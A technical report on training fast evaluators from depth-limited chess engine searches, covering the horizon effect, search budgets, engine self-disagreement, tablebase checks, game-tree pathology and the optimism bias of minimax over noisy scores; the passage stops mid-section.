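# Depth-limited search as an imperfect gold standard for training evaluators

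## What a search-based reference judge is and where its limits come from

A chess engine is a computer program that evaluates chess positions and chooses moves. Strong engines usually have two parts. A quick scoring routine gives a position a number without looking ahead, and a search tries out moves and replies and applies the routine to the positions they lead to. Searching takes longer but usually gives a better answer, so developers often train a new scoring routine on search results, teaching it to predict what a search would return without running one. When correct answers are scarce, builders of other AI systems similarly train a fast evaluator on the verdicts of a slower judge.

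In this report, the reference is the slower judge, the student is the fast evaluator, and the truth is the correct verdict. The reference only approximates the truth, and how closely depends partly on its budget, the effort it may use on one verdict. A student trained on the reference's verdicts can learn its mistakes along with its knowledge.

Chess is convenient for studying this problem because every position has a correct verdict, even if nobody knows it. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) argues that because chess involves no chance and both players can see everything, in any position either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can hold a draw. But there are too many possible games to check them all. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side can be played in roughly a thousand ways, and a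 game of 40 such pairs has some 10^120 possible courses. A machine checking one of them every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Every practical engine therefore stops searching before the end of the game and estimates the result.

### How a search arrives at a score

The possible continuations of a game form a tree, with the current position as the root and each legal move as a branch to a new position. A ply is one move by one player. Where the program stops searching, it scores the position without looking further ahead, and this score is called a static evaluation. Shannon's sample formula added up each side's pieces at their customary values (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn), took off half a point for each weak pawn, added a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracted Black's total from White's. Shannon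 conceded that such principles hold only statistically and that all of them probably have counterexamples.

The search then uses minimax to carry the scores at the ends of the lines back to the root. Scores are written from White's side, so White always picks the branch with the highest score and Black the one with the lowest, and each position takes the score of the branch picked. The score that reaches the root is called the backed-up value, and it is the search's evaluation of the position.

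An invented example shows how much the stopping point matters. White is to move and can take a pawn with a rook or leave the rook where it is. Scores are in pawns, and positive scores favor White.

| White's move | Black's reply | Static evaluation after 2 plies | Backed-up value from 2 further plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes pawn | Pawn move that traps the rook | +1 | −4 |
| Rook takes pawn | Anything else | +2 | +2 |
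| Rook stays | Attack on a weak white pawn | 0 | −1 |
| Rook stays | Anything else | +1 | +1 |

A 2-ply search can use only the static evaluations. If the rook takes the pawn, Black chooses +1 over +2; if the rook stays, Black chooses 0 over +1. The search returns the higher value for White, +1, and recommends the capture.

A 4-ply search follows every line for one more white move and one more black reply. Suppose White has two ways of trying to rescue the rook after the trapping move, and Black's best replies leave scores of −4 and −5. White chooses −4, which is the extra pawn minus a rook. The capture now scores −4 and the stay-at-home move −1, so the search selects leaving the rook where it is and returns −1, which favours Black instead of White. Both searches used the same scoring rule and arithmetic, but the shorter one stopped after Black had trapped the rook and before Black took it,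 when White was still a pawn ahead on a count of the pieces.

Berliner (1973) named this failure the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* and traced it to the interaction between the static evaluation and the rule for ending the search. Shannon had already warned that static scores mean little in the middle of an exchange of pieces, and programmers responded with quiescence search, which plays out the captures at the end of each line before scoring it. This helps only with threats that consist of captures.

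Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, retells Berliner's best-known example. Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop, and the program, playing White, searches three plies ahead. If White first pushes a pawn to where Black can capture it, the push, the capture and the bishop's retreat fill all three plies. The quiescence search then finds no capture that wins the bishop, because Black's next step is a quiet pawn move. So the program gives up a pawn to save a bishop that it will lose anyway. On the next turn, it gives up a rook for a lesser piece to delay the loss again. Searching a few plies deeper exposes this particular delay, but a longer series of delays can produce the same mistake at the new horizon.

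### Centipawns and win chances

Engines traditionally report scores in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn, so the verdicts above would read +100 and −100. For many purposes the scale is awkward. Lichess, a free chess site, points out that losing 300 centipawns in an equal position is a major blunder, while losing 300 in a game that is already won hardly matters. The site therefore converts a score of c centipawns into a win percentage with a curve fitted to real games, which simplifies to

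Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 c)).

A drop from 0 to −300 centipawns lowers White's win percentage from 50% to about 25%, while a drop from +1000 to +700 lowers it only from 97.5% to about 93%. The choice of scale matters for training because if a student minimises its error in centipawns, much of its training will go into distinguishing one crushing advantage from another.

Win percentages also vary, because each describes what tends to happen when players of a given strength play on from a position. Lichess bases its percentages on games between players rated around 2300, who are strong amateurs and lesser masters, and its curve converts a score of +100 centipawns to 59%. The developers of Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, have rescaled its scores so that +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning when Stockfish plays itself. On that scale 0.00 means an almost certain draw, whereas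 Lichess shows 0.00 as 50%. Neither percentage is the position's true value in Shannon's sense, which can only be a win, a draw or a loss.

### What a search budget buys

The user of an engine also has to tell it when to stop. python-chess is a programming library for controlling engines, and its manual page, *UCI engine communication*, lists separate limits for depth in plies, nodes (positions searched) and milliseconds. A depth limit lets the effort vary, since a crowded position takes far more work than a bare endgame to search to the same number of plies. With a node limit, the effort is constant and the depth varies. With a time limit, the result also depends on the machine's speed, so two computers can give the same position different labels.

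Depth is the least literal of the three. According to Stockfish's documentation, a search that examined every move would reach depth 8 or perhaps 10. Modern engines go much further by discarding most branches (pruning), searching doubtful ones less deeply (reductions) and following forcing moves such as checks beyond the nominal limit (extensions). At high depths, Stockfish 15.1 considered only about 1.5 moves per ply on average, which gives some 640 million positions at depth 50 (1.5^50). With 30 moves per ply, there would be close to 10^74. Because it searches so selectively, Stockfish sometimes misses a short checkmate until it reaches a high depth, when a plain minimax search would have found it much sooner. A verdict can therefore be wrong because of moves skipped within the tree, as well as because of errors at its edge.

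Search budgets for labels can be small. *chessmodel data*, a public training set for a student model, takes its labels from Stockfish 18 at 10,000 nodes per position. In Stockfish's documentation, even a million nodes counts as shallow analysis.

### Why developers train a student on search verdicts

A trained student is faster than the search-based judge, and it can also serve as the static evaluation inside another search. Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, so a judge that took even a thousandth of a second per position would be too slow to use there.

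The idea is almost as old as game-playing programs. In 1959 Samuel, an IBM researcher, described a checkers program that usually had about 30 seconds for each move and scored positions with a weighted sum of features. The program saved its static score for a position, waited until both sides had moved, and compared the saved score with the backed-up value of the new position. If the backed-up value was higher, the features that had counted in the position's favour deserved more weight. Samuel acknowledged a logical difficulty in using the scoring formula as the only yardstick for improving that same formula, but argued that its quality matters less the further ahead the program looks. Samuel also fixed one term by hand, the advantage in pieces, to give the program some outside indication of which positions were better. The program learned to play better than Samuel. *Some Studies in Machine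 Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* described a later version as greatly improved, but it still could not outplay checkers masters.

*Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search* (Veness, Silver and colleagues, 2009) gives the reason for training an evaluator, the student, to match a search. If the student matches a search of depth D exactly, then a search of depth k with the student at its leaves is equivalent to a search of depth k + D with the old evaluation. For example, a student that exactly reproduced the scores of a 2-ply search would make a 4-ply search equivalent to a 6-ply one. Real students match only roughly, so the gain is smaller.

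Each search produces a value for every position in its tree, including the root, and their method, TreeStrap, nudges the student's scores for all of these positions towards their search values. Veness and colleagues compared it with a variant that updated only the root's score. Both started from small random weights and trained through self-play. In a tournament between the resulting programs, the root-only version reached a rating of 1362 and TreeStrap reached 2157. On this scale, the untrained program stood at 250, and a lead of 300 to 500 points means winning about 85% to 95% of the time. Veness and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the many strange positions in search trees that no sensible game would reach. A student used inside a search has to score those positions too, and one trained only on positions from actual play has had little practice at it.

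In later work, the student was a neural network. Stockfish added a network evaluation in 2020, which gained about 90 rating points in test matches. Its developers had trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions searched to moderate depth. For Stockfish 19, the reference was instead a strong network from Leela, a rival engine built around a much larger and slower evaluator. The developers used that network to rescore all of the hundreds of billions of positions they trained on.

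### Truth, reference and student

These arrangements involve a student, a reference and the truth, so there are three distances to consider. The distance from the reference to the truth is the reference's own error, and the distance from the student to the reference measures how well the student has copied it. Users care about the distance from the student to the truth.

Training measures only how far the student is from the reference, since the reference supplies the targets. Testing the student on positions kept out of training has the same limit, because their labels come from the same reference. If the 2-ply search from the rook example supplied the labels, a student that answered +1 would be marked correct in both training and testing, and it would still recommend losing a rook. Chess developers can partly avoid this problem by having programs play each other, because the result of a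 game does not depend on the reference's evaluations. The ratings quoted above come from such games, but they measure the strength of a whole program and don't identify the positions that its evaluator gets wrong.

The harm done by the reference's errors depends on their kind. Random errors average out over many labels because the student cannot predict them from its input. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) gives a position from a 1927 game in which Stockfish 12 first chooses a knight move and only after some time switches to a pawn push, with a score that reflects White's large advantage. A search that stops just before the switch gives a score that is much too low. Errors from such early stops are random if they favour White in some positions and Black in others, and nothing on the board indicates which.

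A student can learn systematic error because it recurs on a recognisable kind of position. Klein's example is a 2008 game between the engine Rybka and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. Interlocked pawns had closed the board, and Rybka was ahead in material. Its evaluation counted the material but misjudged the pawn structure, so Rybka avoided a draw by repetition, eventually made a bad move and lost. An engine with this weakness will repeatedly overrate the side with more material in blocked positions, and a student can easily detect blocked pawns.

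A shared error is a case that the student and the reference get wrong in the same way. In Berliner's trapped bishop example, suppose a 3-ply reference scores the position as though the pawn sacrifice had saved the bishop, when the bishop is still lost. If a student trained on many such labels makes the same mistake, this case counts as a success when measuring agreement, the share of cases on which student and reference give the same verdict.

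Two other kinds of reference have a budget but no game tree. The first evaluates a step in a worked solution, such as a solution to a mathematics problem, by having a model continue from that step several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Its budget is the number of attempts. The second is a language model that reviews a piece of work, such as a proof or a change to a program, and reasons in writing before giving a verdict. Its budget is the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write) it may use.

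## Checking how far the reference disagrees with itself

A developer can find out how much a reference's verdicts depend on its budget without knowing which verdicts are correct. The developer runs the reference on a sample of the cases that need labels, first at the budget planned for training and then at a larger one. If the two verdicts on a case contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

Some verdicts would have changed even at the same budget, so the developer should also repeat one of the runs. If 8% of verdicts change on a plain repeat and 20% change at the larger budget, the budget accounts for roughly the remaining 12 points. Language-model reviewers need the same control, since their verdicts can vary from run to run. Engines also vary when they split a search across processor threads. In *stockfish different evaluation values*, on a computer-chess forum, Guenther, elcabesa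 and tissatussa (2018) discuss a Stockfish search on two threads that gave different best moves on its first and second runs, with scores of −52 and −50 centipawns.

A search on a single thread gives the same result every time. In *Stockfish randomicity*, syzygy (2023), a poster on the same forum, calls this a fake determinism, because changing the size of the hash table (the memory where an engine keeps positions it has already searched) is enough to produce different moves. Repeating the search on one thread therefore doesn't reveal the variation. To see it, the developer has to change a setting that shouldn't affect the move, such as the hash table size.

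One such change is to mirror the position, swapping the colours and flipping the board, which should only reverse the sign of the score. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues show a position from a Magnus Carlsen game that Stockfish 15 scored at +0.66 at depth 20. It scored the mirror image at −2.17 instead of −0.66. They traced most such discrepancies to the order in which the engine examines moves. Stockfish was much more consistent on positions from real games and at greater depths, and they report that for each position there is a depth beyond which the discrepancy disappears.

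### Which changes to count

Here is an invented sample of five positions, scored in pawns from White's side.

| Position | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | +3.0 |
| B | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| C | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| D | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| E | −1.5 | −2.2 |

If the verdict is which side stands better, it changed in C and D, so the rate of changed verdicts is 40%. On the Lichess curve, however, each of these changes moves White's win percentage by less than two points. If A had gone from +2.0 to −2.0 and the other four evaluations had not changed, the rate would have been only 20%, but White's win percentage in A would have fallen from 68% to 32%. So the developer should also weight each change by how much it moves the win percentage.

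Rank correlation measures how similarly the two budgets order the positions. It is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Here it is 0.9, because only C and D have swapped places. It ignores stretching of the scale, such as the wider gaps between A, B and E at the larger budget.

When the verdict is a move, the size of a disagreement is the larger search's score for its own move minus its score for the smaller search's move. Guid (2010), in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, used a related measure to estimate how difficult positions are. Each time searching one ply deeper changed the engine's best move, the measure increased by the difference in score between the best and second-best moves. Guid rejected a simple count of changes because it would include switches between equally good moves.

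### An engine that judged world champions

Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko, computer scientists at the University of Ljubljana, encountered the problem of an unstable reference in 2006, when they used the open-source engine Crafty to compare fourteen world chess champions. They took the champions' moves from title matches between 1886 and 2006. For each move, they compared Crafty's score for its own preferred move with its score for the champion's move, then averaged the differences. At a search depth of 12 plies, Crafty ranked José Raúl Capablanca first, with an average loss of 0.10 pawns per move, and Wilhelm Steinitz last, with 0.23.

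*Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, a later summary by Guid and Bratko, illustrates how much such scores depend on the engine. Ten programs searched to 12 plies from a position in a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca. Their scores ran from −0.35 to +0.20, so they differed even on which side stood better. Two successive versions of one program, Deep Shredder, gave −0.35 and 0.00.

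Search depth also mattered. Guid had the engines search more than 40,000 positions from the title matches at every depth from 2 to 12 plies, with quiescence search at the end of each line. The table shows how often one more ply changed the best move, and the average score, for two groups of positions, sorted by each engine's own score at 12 plies.

| Engine and 12-ply score | Best move changed from 2 to 3 plies | Best move changed from 11 to 12 plies | Mean score at 3 plies | Mean score at 12 plies |
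|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty, 0 to +1 | 36.0% | 23.2% | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Crafty, +2 or more | 37.4% | 17.9% | 2.64 | 3.68 |
| Rybka 2, 0 to +1 | 28.6% | 19.0% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Rybka 2, +2 or more | 22.4% | 12.2% | 2.49 | 3.75 |

Even at 12 plies, one more ply changed Crafty's choice in nearly a quarter of the roughly balanced positions. A third of those changes went back to the move it had chosen two plies earlier, and another third went to a move it had not chosen at any shallower depth. The stronger engine, Rybka 2, changed its choice less often.

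The rankings of clearly different players hardly changed, however. Crafty placed Capablanca ahead of Max Euwe, and Euwe ahead of Steinitz, at every depth down to 2 plies. Three stronger programs also put them in this order at every depth, although the average losses differed considerably between programs. From the Crafty results, Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) concluded that a stronger program, a deeper search or more positions would be unlikely to reverse the order of players whose scores differ significantly. This conclusion covers only 52.7% of the 91 possible pairs of champions, because the scores of the other pairs did not differ significantly.

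Critics had objected from the start that Crafty, rated about 2620, was weaker than many of the players it was used to judge. In *Computer analysis of world champions*, Riis (2006) argued that the method measured which champion played most like Crafty. Riis cited a crushing bishop move, perhaps the only way to win, that Garry Kasparov played against Nigel Short in 2001. At 12 plies, Crafty marked the move down by more than two pawns and did not rank it among its 20 best. It also penalised Bobby Fischer by 0.41 pawns for a capture that, according to Riis, was the only clear win.

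Guid and Bratko replied with a small calculation. Suppose a player finds the best move with probability p, the engine finds it with probability c, and each position also offers n inferior moves, all equally likely as mistakes. The engine credits the player when both find the best move or when both make the same mistake, so the player's reported accuracy is

p′ = p × c + (1 − p)(1 − c) / n.

With c = 0.7 and n = 10, players who find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time score 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9% respectively. All three scores are far too low, but their order is right, and the player as strong as the engine gains no advantage. The formula preserves the order whenever c exceeds 1/(n + 1), here about 9%, the accuracy of an engine that picks moves at random.

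The calculation assumes that the engine's mistakes are independent of the players' mistakes and equally common in everyone's games. Riis in effect disputed the second assumption. If the engine found the best move in only half of the positions that the 90% player tends to reach, that player's reported accuracy would be 45.5%, the lowest of the three. The champions' results show some sign of this. When Guid and Bratko repeated the analysis with the much stronger Rybka 3, most of the order stayed the same, but Fischer, one of the two players whose moves Riis had cited, did markedly better, and Kasparov, the other, overtook Anatoly Karpov.

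Because the champions' rankings had varied with search depth, Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta saw no reason in *Chess Performance Benchmarking* to treat Crafty's 12-ply ranking as definitive, even if the outliers seemed established.

A developer should be stricter than that about training labels. A champion's score averages hundreds or thousands of positions, so many of the engine's misjudgements cancel out. A student learns from the label on each position, and a reference can rank players correctly while mislabelling many of those positions.

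### Scores that grow with depth

In the table above, the average score of the balanced positions barely changes between 3 and 12 plies, while that of the winning positions rises by more than a pawn. Deeper searches tend to score won positions higher and lost positions lower, which Guid calls the monotonicity property. Sorting positions by their 12-ply score probably exaggerates the rise, since it selects positions whose scores happened to go up, but there is also a reason to expect a rise.

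Guid found that one version of Rybka, when searching 4 plies or more, gave the same score of +4.92 to every winning position with king and rook against a lone king, so its scores gave it no basis for choosing between them. In games from 100 such positions, it several times failed to give checkmate within the 50 moves that the rules allow, even with a 12-ply search. With a 2-ply search, its scores rose as the win came closer, and it won every game. A useful score therefore reflects how near the win is as well as who is winning, and a deeper search evaluates positions nearer the win.

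Scores from different depths are not directly comparable. Guid's example is a winning position for Mikhail Botvinnik against Vasily Smyslov in their 1954 title match, where White can advance a pawn or attack a bishop with the knight. The pawn move is better because the knight move gives Black practical chances of reaching a drawn endgame, and Crafty scored the pawn move higher at every depth from 7 to 17 plies. Between those depths, the pawn move's score rose from 2.77 to 4.54 and the knight move's from 1.55 to 3.82. If an engine searched the pawn move to 11 plies (3.24) and the knight move to 17 (3.82), it would wrongly choose the knight move.

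In a training set that mixes depths, two equally good positions can also receive targets more than a pawn apart because one was searched more deeply. The student is not given the depth, so random variation in depth would only add noise. Under a time or node limit, though, simple endgames are searched more deeply, and the student could learn to score winning endgames above equally good middlegames. Guid and Bratko recommend a fixed depth for computer analysis of games, and they warn that their own figures may not be comparable with those from a study of 617,446 positions that limited each search by time.

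The two-budget test needs the same care, because a rise from +3 to +4 in a won position counts as a full pawn of disagreement in centipawns even though both scores indicate a win. Rank correlation is less sensitive to this, provided that each column of scores comes from searches of uniform depth.

### When a different verdict hardly affects the model

Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, compared two search depths and then measured how the difference affected a trained model. Matilda predicts which move a human player will choose. It starts with the 16 most likely moves according to Maia-3, a network trained on human games, and adjusts their probabilities using several kinds of information, including Stockfish's score for each move. Carlson obtained most of these scores from searches to depth 14, with a 10-second limit.

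To check whether depth 14 was deep enough, Carlson searched a sample of 181,000 rows, each representing one decision by one player, at both depth 14 and depth 21, with a 30-second limit on the deeper search. About half of the sample came from engine accounts or accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules, so the statistics cover only the 89,692 rows from verified humans. The two rankings of the candidate moves had a rank correlation of 0.869, and the best candidate was the same in 67.8% of rows.

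Carlson then gave the depth-21 scores to a version of the model trained on depth-14 scores. For players rated 2800 to 3000, the model's improvement over Maia-3 in prediction error rose from 4.7% to 4.8%. Above 3000, with only 6,426 rows, it rose from 18.0% to 19.9%. The depth-14 search was good enough for most of these players, and the deeper search took 15.25 times as long in a timing test on 300 positions.

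This is weaker evidence about students than it looks, because Matilda is trained to predict human moves and uses the engine's scores only as inputs. Training can therefore teach it to discount scores that don't help predict those moves. A student is trained to predict the reference's scores themselves, so its training doesn't teach it to discount them. Carlson also changed the scores without retraining the model. The equivalent check for a student would be to train one copy on each set of labels and compare the two.

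### Agreement on the same mistake

A low rate of changed verdicts does not prove that the verdicts are right. Guid imagines a program that always picks the first legal move in alphabetical order. Its choice would never change with search depth, but it would play terribly.

Real engines come close to this in fortresses, positions where one side has more material but cannot break through. In one of Guid's examples, White can capture the black queen with a knight. Every leading program of the time chose the capture, which led to a high score. But once a black pawn recaptures, Black's position is impregnable and the game is a draw. Guid had Rybka search 20 known fortresses at depths from 2 to 20 plies and found that the scores did not keep rising with depth the way they do in won positions. A high score that stops rising is a useful warning for an engine designer. But a two-budget test counts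 the same flat score as agreement, so the developer would need an outside source, such as exact endgame results, to discover that both searches had scored a draw as a win.

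## Checking whether a deeper search is closer to the truth

For chess positions with few pieces, tablebases are an outside source of this kind. A tablebase is a database that gives the exact result of each of these positions under perfect play. Its builders start from the checkmates and work backwards, one move at a time, until they know the result of every position. Complete public tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

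*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) notes that a chess engine plays strong moves in any position but usually cannot guarantee that they are the best, while a tablebase looks up perfect play for a small part of chess. A developer can therefore run the reference search on tablebase positions at several budgets and count how many verdicts are wrong at each budget, not just how many change between budgets.

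### Leela in the small endings

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, ran this test on Leela, the engine whose network later labelled Stockfish's training positions. Leela's network outputs a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates the result from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Leela uses Monte Carlo tree search rather than minimax. Each simulation follows a promising line, adds a new position to the tree and scores it with the value output. A move's score is the average over the positions examined beneath it. The policy guides the early simulations, but the averages have more influence as the search continues.

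The test covered three endings with a lone king on one side and six with a king and one other piece on each side. Haque and colleagues kept only positions where the choice of move could change the result, about 20.7 million in all, and had Leela choose one move in each. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A move that only delayed a win did not count as a mistake.

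The table gives the number of mistakes in the four-piece endings. The counts for 800 and 1,600 simulations come from *On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021), the master's thesis that the article is based on.

| Ending (kings omitted) | Positions | Network alone | 400 simulations | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v. queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
| Queen v. rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
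| Rook v. rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn v. pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 129 | 52 |
| Pawn v. queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Pawn v. rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 73 | 26 |

Across these endings, the network alone made 47,581 mistakes, and a search of 1,600 simulations made 89. In the three-piece endings, 400 simulations were enough for perfect play. On these positions, more simulations bring the reference much closer to the truth.

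The quality of the network mattered even more. Haque and colleagues tested an early version of Leela's network, saved after only 60 training updates from random play. Without search, it made mistakes in a tenth of the four-piece positions. With 1,600 simulations, it still made 79,991 mistakes, more than the strong network made without search.

Mistakes also become more common as pieces are added. Haque tested the strong network on a sample of 830,716 positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen. With 1,600 simulations, it made mistakes in 0.028% of them, more than 60 times its rate in the four-piece endings. No tablebase covers the crowded positions of the middlegame, so the error rate there is unknown.

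### Where a small search undid a correct choice

Haque lists 19 four-piece positions in which the network alone chose correctly but the searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations all chose incorrectly. These positions make up about a fifth of the 89 mistakes that remained at 1,600 simulations.

In one of them, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Advancing the pawn two squares wins, while moving the king to b3 only draws. The policy gave the pawn move 35.6% and the king move 34.8%. But the value output was 0.11 for the position after the pawn move and 0.15 after the king move, so the search switched to the king move. At about 2,200 simulations, it reached lines in which both pawns become queens and White then wins Black's queen. From 2,700 simulations on, Leela played the pawn move.

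Leela took much longer on a five-piece position. It chose a winning move for the first 36 simulations, then chose drawing moves until simulation 80,187. A test at 400 and 1,600 simulations would have found the same wrong move both times. Haque explains this by noting that a move's score averages the value output over the positions beneath it. If the value output is wrong throughout that part of the tree, more simulations only add wrong scores to the average until the search reaches positions where the value output is correct.

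These counts concern moves, but a reference can choose the right move and still give the position an inaccurate score, which is a problem for a student trained on scores. After the winning pawn move, the network's value was 0.11, close to a draw, although White is winning. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) notes that Leela gives exactly 1 or −1 only when it has found a forced checkmate.

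### Models in which deeper search does worse

Leela's stubborn positions are exceptions, but around 1980 Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently found mathematical models in which searching deeper usually makes decisions worse. This effect, called game-tree pathology, was puzzling because chess and checkers programs were clearly getting stronger by searching deeper.

Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, work through one level of such a model. Every position is a win or a loss for White, and the static evaluation mistakes one for the other with probability e, independently for each position. White is to move and has two moves, so the position is a win if at least one of them leads to a win. A 1-ply search evaluates the two resulting positions. With e = 10%, the search gets the position at the root wrong this often:

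| True results of the two moves | What the search must get wrong | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| Both win | Both moves | e² = 1% |
| One wins, one loses | The winning move only | e(1 − e) = 9% |
| Both lose | At least one move | 1 − (1 − e)² = 19% |

Evaluating the root directly would be wrong 10% of the time. Searching helps if White has a winning move, but in a lost position it nearly doubles the error rate, because misjudging a single losing move as winning is enough to make the result wrong.

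The overall effect depends on how common each case is. Suppose 38.2% of the positions after White's moves are wins for White, the share at which neither player becomes almost certain to win as the game gets longer. The average error then rises from 10% to 11.7% with one ply of search and 14.1% with two. *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* shows that as depth increases, the error approaches 50%, the same as a coin toss.

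*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) shows the same thing in a playable game invented by Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of randomly placed ones and zeros. The players take turns cutting it in half and discarding one half, until a single square remains and decides the winner. The evaluation function counts the ones. Deeper search did worse even though this function becomes far more accurate near the end of the game.

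Nau then changed only how the board was filled. He randomly assigned +1 or −1 to each branch of the game tree and made a final square a one if the numbers on the path to it added up to more than zero. Positions that share most of their history therefore have similar strength. The table shows how often a search found the right move with 14 moves left, when one of the two available moves won and the other lost.

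| Plies searched | Squares filled independently | Neighbouring positions similar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 (settles the game) | 100% | 100% |

### Why chess mostly escapes

Nau concluded that chess probably resembles the second game. A strong position tends to lead to other strong positions, so the evaluations of neighbouring moves support one another. Beal, and separately Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams, reached the same conclusion in 1982.

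Pearl doubted that the similarity in chess is strong enough, since one bad move can spoil almost any position. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, reports Pearl's calculation that, in one class of games where every line has the same length, the evaluation error would have to fall by more than half with each additional ply to avoid pathology. Pearl instead proposed that real games contain many traps, which are blunders that end the game early. Evaluations close to such an ending are unusually reliable, and a deeper search reaches more of them.

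Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested the effect of deeper search by running a game-playing program with two evaluation functions. With the function that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, deeper search made the program's decisions worse. With the other, which recognised wins at various levels, this pathology disappeared.

In *Pathology in heuristic search*, Mitja Luštrek questions how these models represent error. Luštrek keeps most of Beal's model but gives positions real-number values and adds normally distributed noise of the same size at every depth. A single move changes the value only a little, so positions near an undecided root are also nearly undecided, while many positions further down are clearly won or lost. The noise is much less likely to make a clear win look like a loss than to reverse the result of a nearly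 undecided position. Measured in wins and losses, the evaluation therefore becomes more accurate with depth, enough to outweigh the damage in Beal's model. Lustrek, Gams and Bratko (2005) argue in *Why Minimax Works* that similarity between neighbouring positions is therefore not needed to avoid the pathology. The pathology can still return if the evaluation has too few possible scores or there are too many moves per position.

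Chess probably benefits from all of these properties, and their absence helps to predict where a deeper search may mislead. It may be especially likely to mislead in a position where one move wins, all the similar-looking moves lose, and the game won't end soon. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) searched chess endgame databases for individual positions where looking deeper gives worse results. Deeper search helped overall, but between 5.5% and 9.2% of positions were pathological in this way.

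More search can also worsen decisions in Monte Carlo tree search, the method Leela uses. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024) built artificial games with an adjustable probability that an alternative to the correct move gives up the win. When that probability was 100%, more search produced worse decisions under all the settings they tried, but the effect almost vanished at 50%.

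They also estimated this probability for chess, using 20-ply Stockfish searches as a stand-in for the truth. In about 40% to 50% of the sampled positions, more than nine-tenths of the alternatives changed which side Stockfish favoured. That seems to support Pearl's view that one move can spoil a chess position. But the measure uses only the sign of the score and ignores draws, so a change from slightly better to slightly worse counts as much as a change from winning to losing.

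### Adding noise to an exact evaluation

Unlike the theorists, *Search Versus Knowledge* by Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko started with a real endgame in which the true value of every position was known. They then added a controlled amount of error to the evaluation.

Sadikov and colleagues used the ending of king and rook against king. Their database covers 28,056 positions with Black to move and gives the number of moves White needs to force checkmate, up to 16. They added normally distributed noise to every value, equally likely to make it too high or too low, with a standard deviation that ranged from 0.25 to 20 moves. They then ran minimax searches to every even depth from 2 to 32 plies, using the noisy values at the ends of the lines, and compared each backed-up value with the true one. The program could recognise a stalemate or the loss of the rook, but not checkmate, so it could not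 avoid the noise by searching to mate.

They measured error as the root-mean-square gap between the search's values and the true ones. Even when the initial noise was small, deeper search did not bring this error close to zero. The error fell slightly or stayed level in some cases and grew in others. By this measure, deeper search was of little use or harmful in an endgame with many traps and many similar neighbouring positions.

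The backed-up values, however, were consistently too optimistic for White, underestimating how long checkmate would take, even though the noise had been symmetrical. Most of this bias appeared in the first 2 plies. Sadikov and colleagues then subtracted the average bias at each depth and measured the remaining error, which now fell sharply as the search got deeper. It then levelled off if the initial noise was below about 3 moves, but eventually rose again if the noise was greater.

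They also had White play out 25,233 positions against a perfect defender. Deeper search brought White's play closer to the shortest win, until the improvement levelled off. With initial noise of 5 or 20 moves, White could not give checkmate within the 50-move limit. So for the moderately noisy evaluations, deeper searches chose better moves, but their scores were no more accurate and sometimes less so.

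### How picking the best score inflates it

The bias comes from the last choice in each line. White picks the move with the best score, which may be the best because the move is good or because the noise in the score happened to be favourable.

To find the size of the effect, suppose White has n equally good moves, and the static evaluation scores each with independent, normally distributed noise that averages zero and has standard deviation s. The position is worth exactly as much as any of these moves, so whatever the noise adds to the highest score is overrating. For two moves with errors a and b, the higher error is

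max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2.

The first term averages zero. In the second, a − b has standard deviation √2 × s, and the average absolute value of a mean-zero normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Half of √2 × √(2/π) × s is s/√π, so the search overrates the position by about 0.56s on average. For ten moves, numerical integration gives 1.54s.

Taking the best score also makes the result less variable, because an unlucky low score on one move doesn't matter if another move scores higher. The table shows the two effects separately.

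| Equally good moves | Average overrating | Random variation left | Total root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00s | 1.00s |
| 2 | 0.56s | 0.83s | 1.00s |
| 10 | 1.54s | 0.59s | 1.65s |

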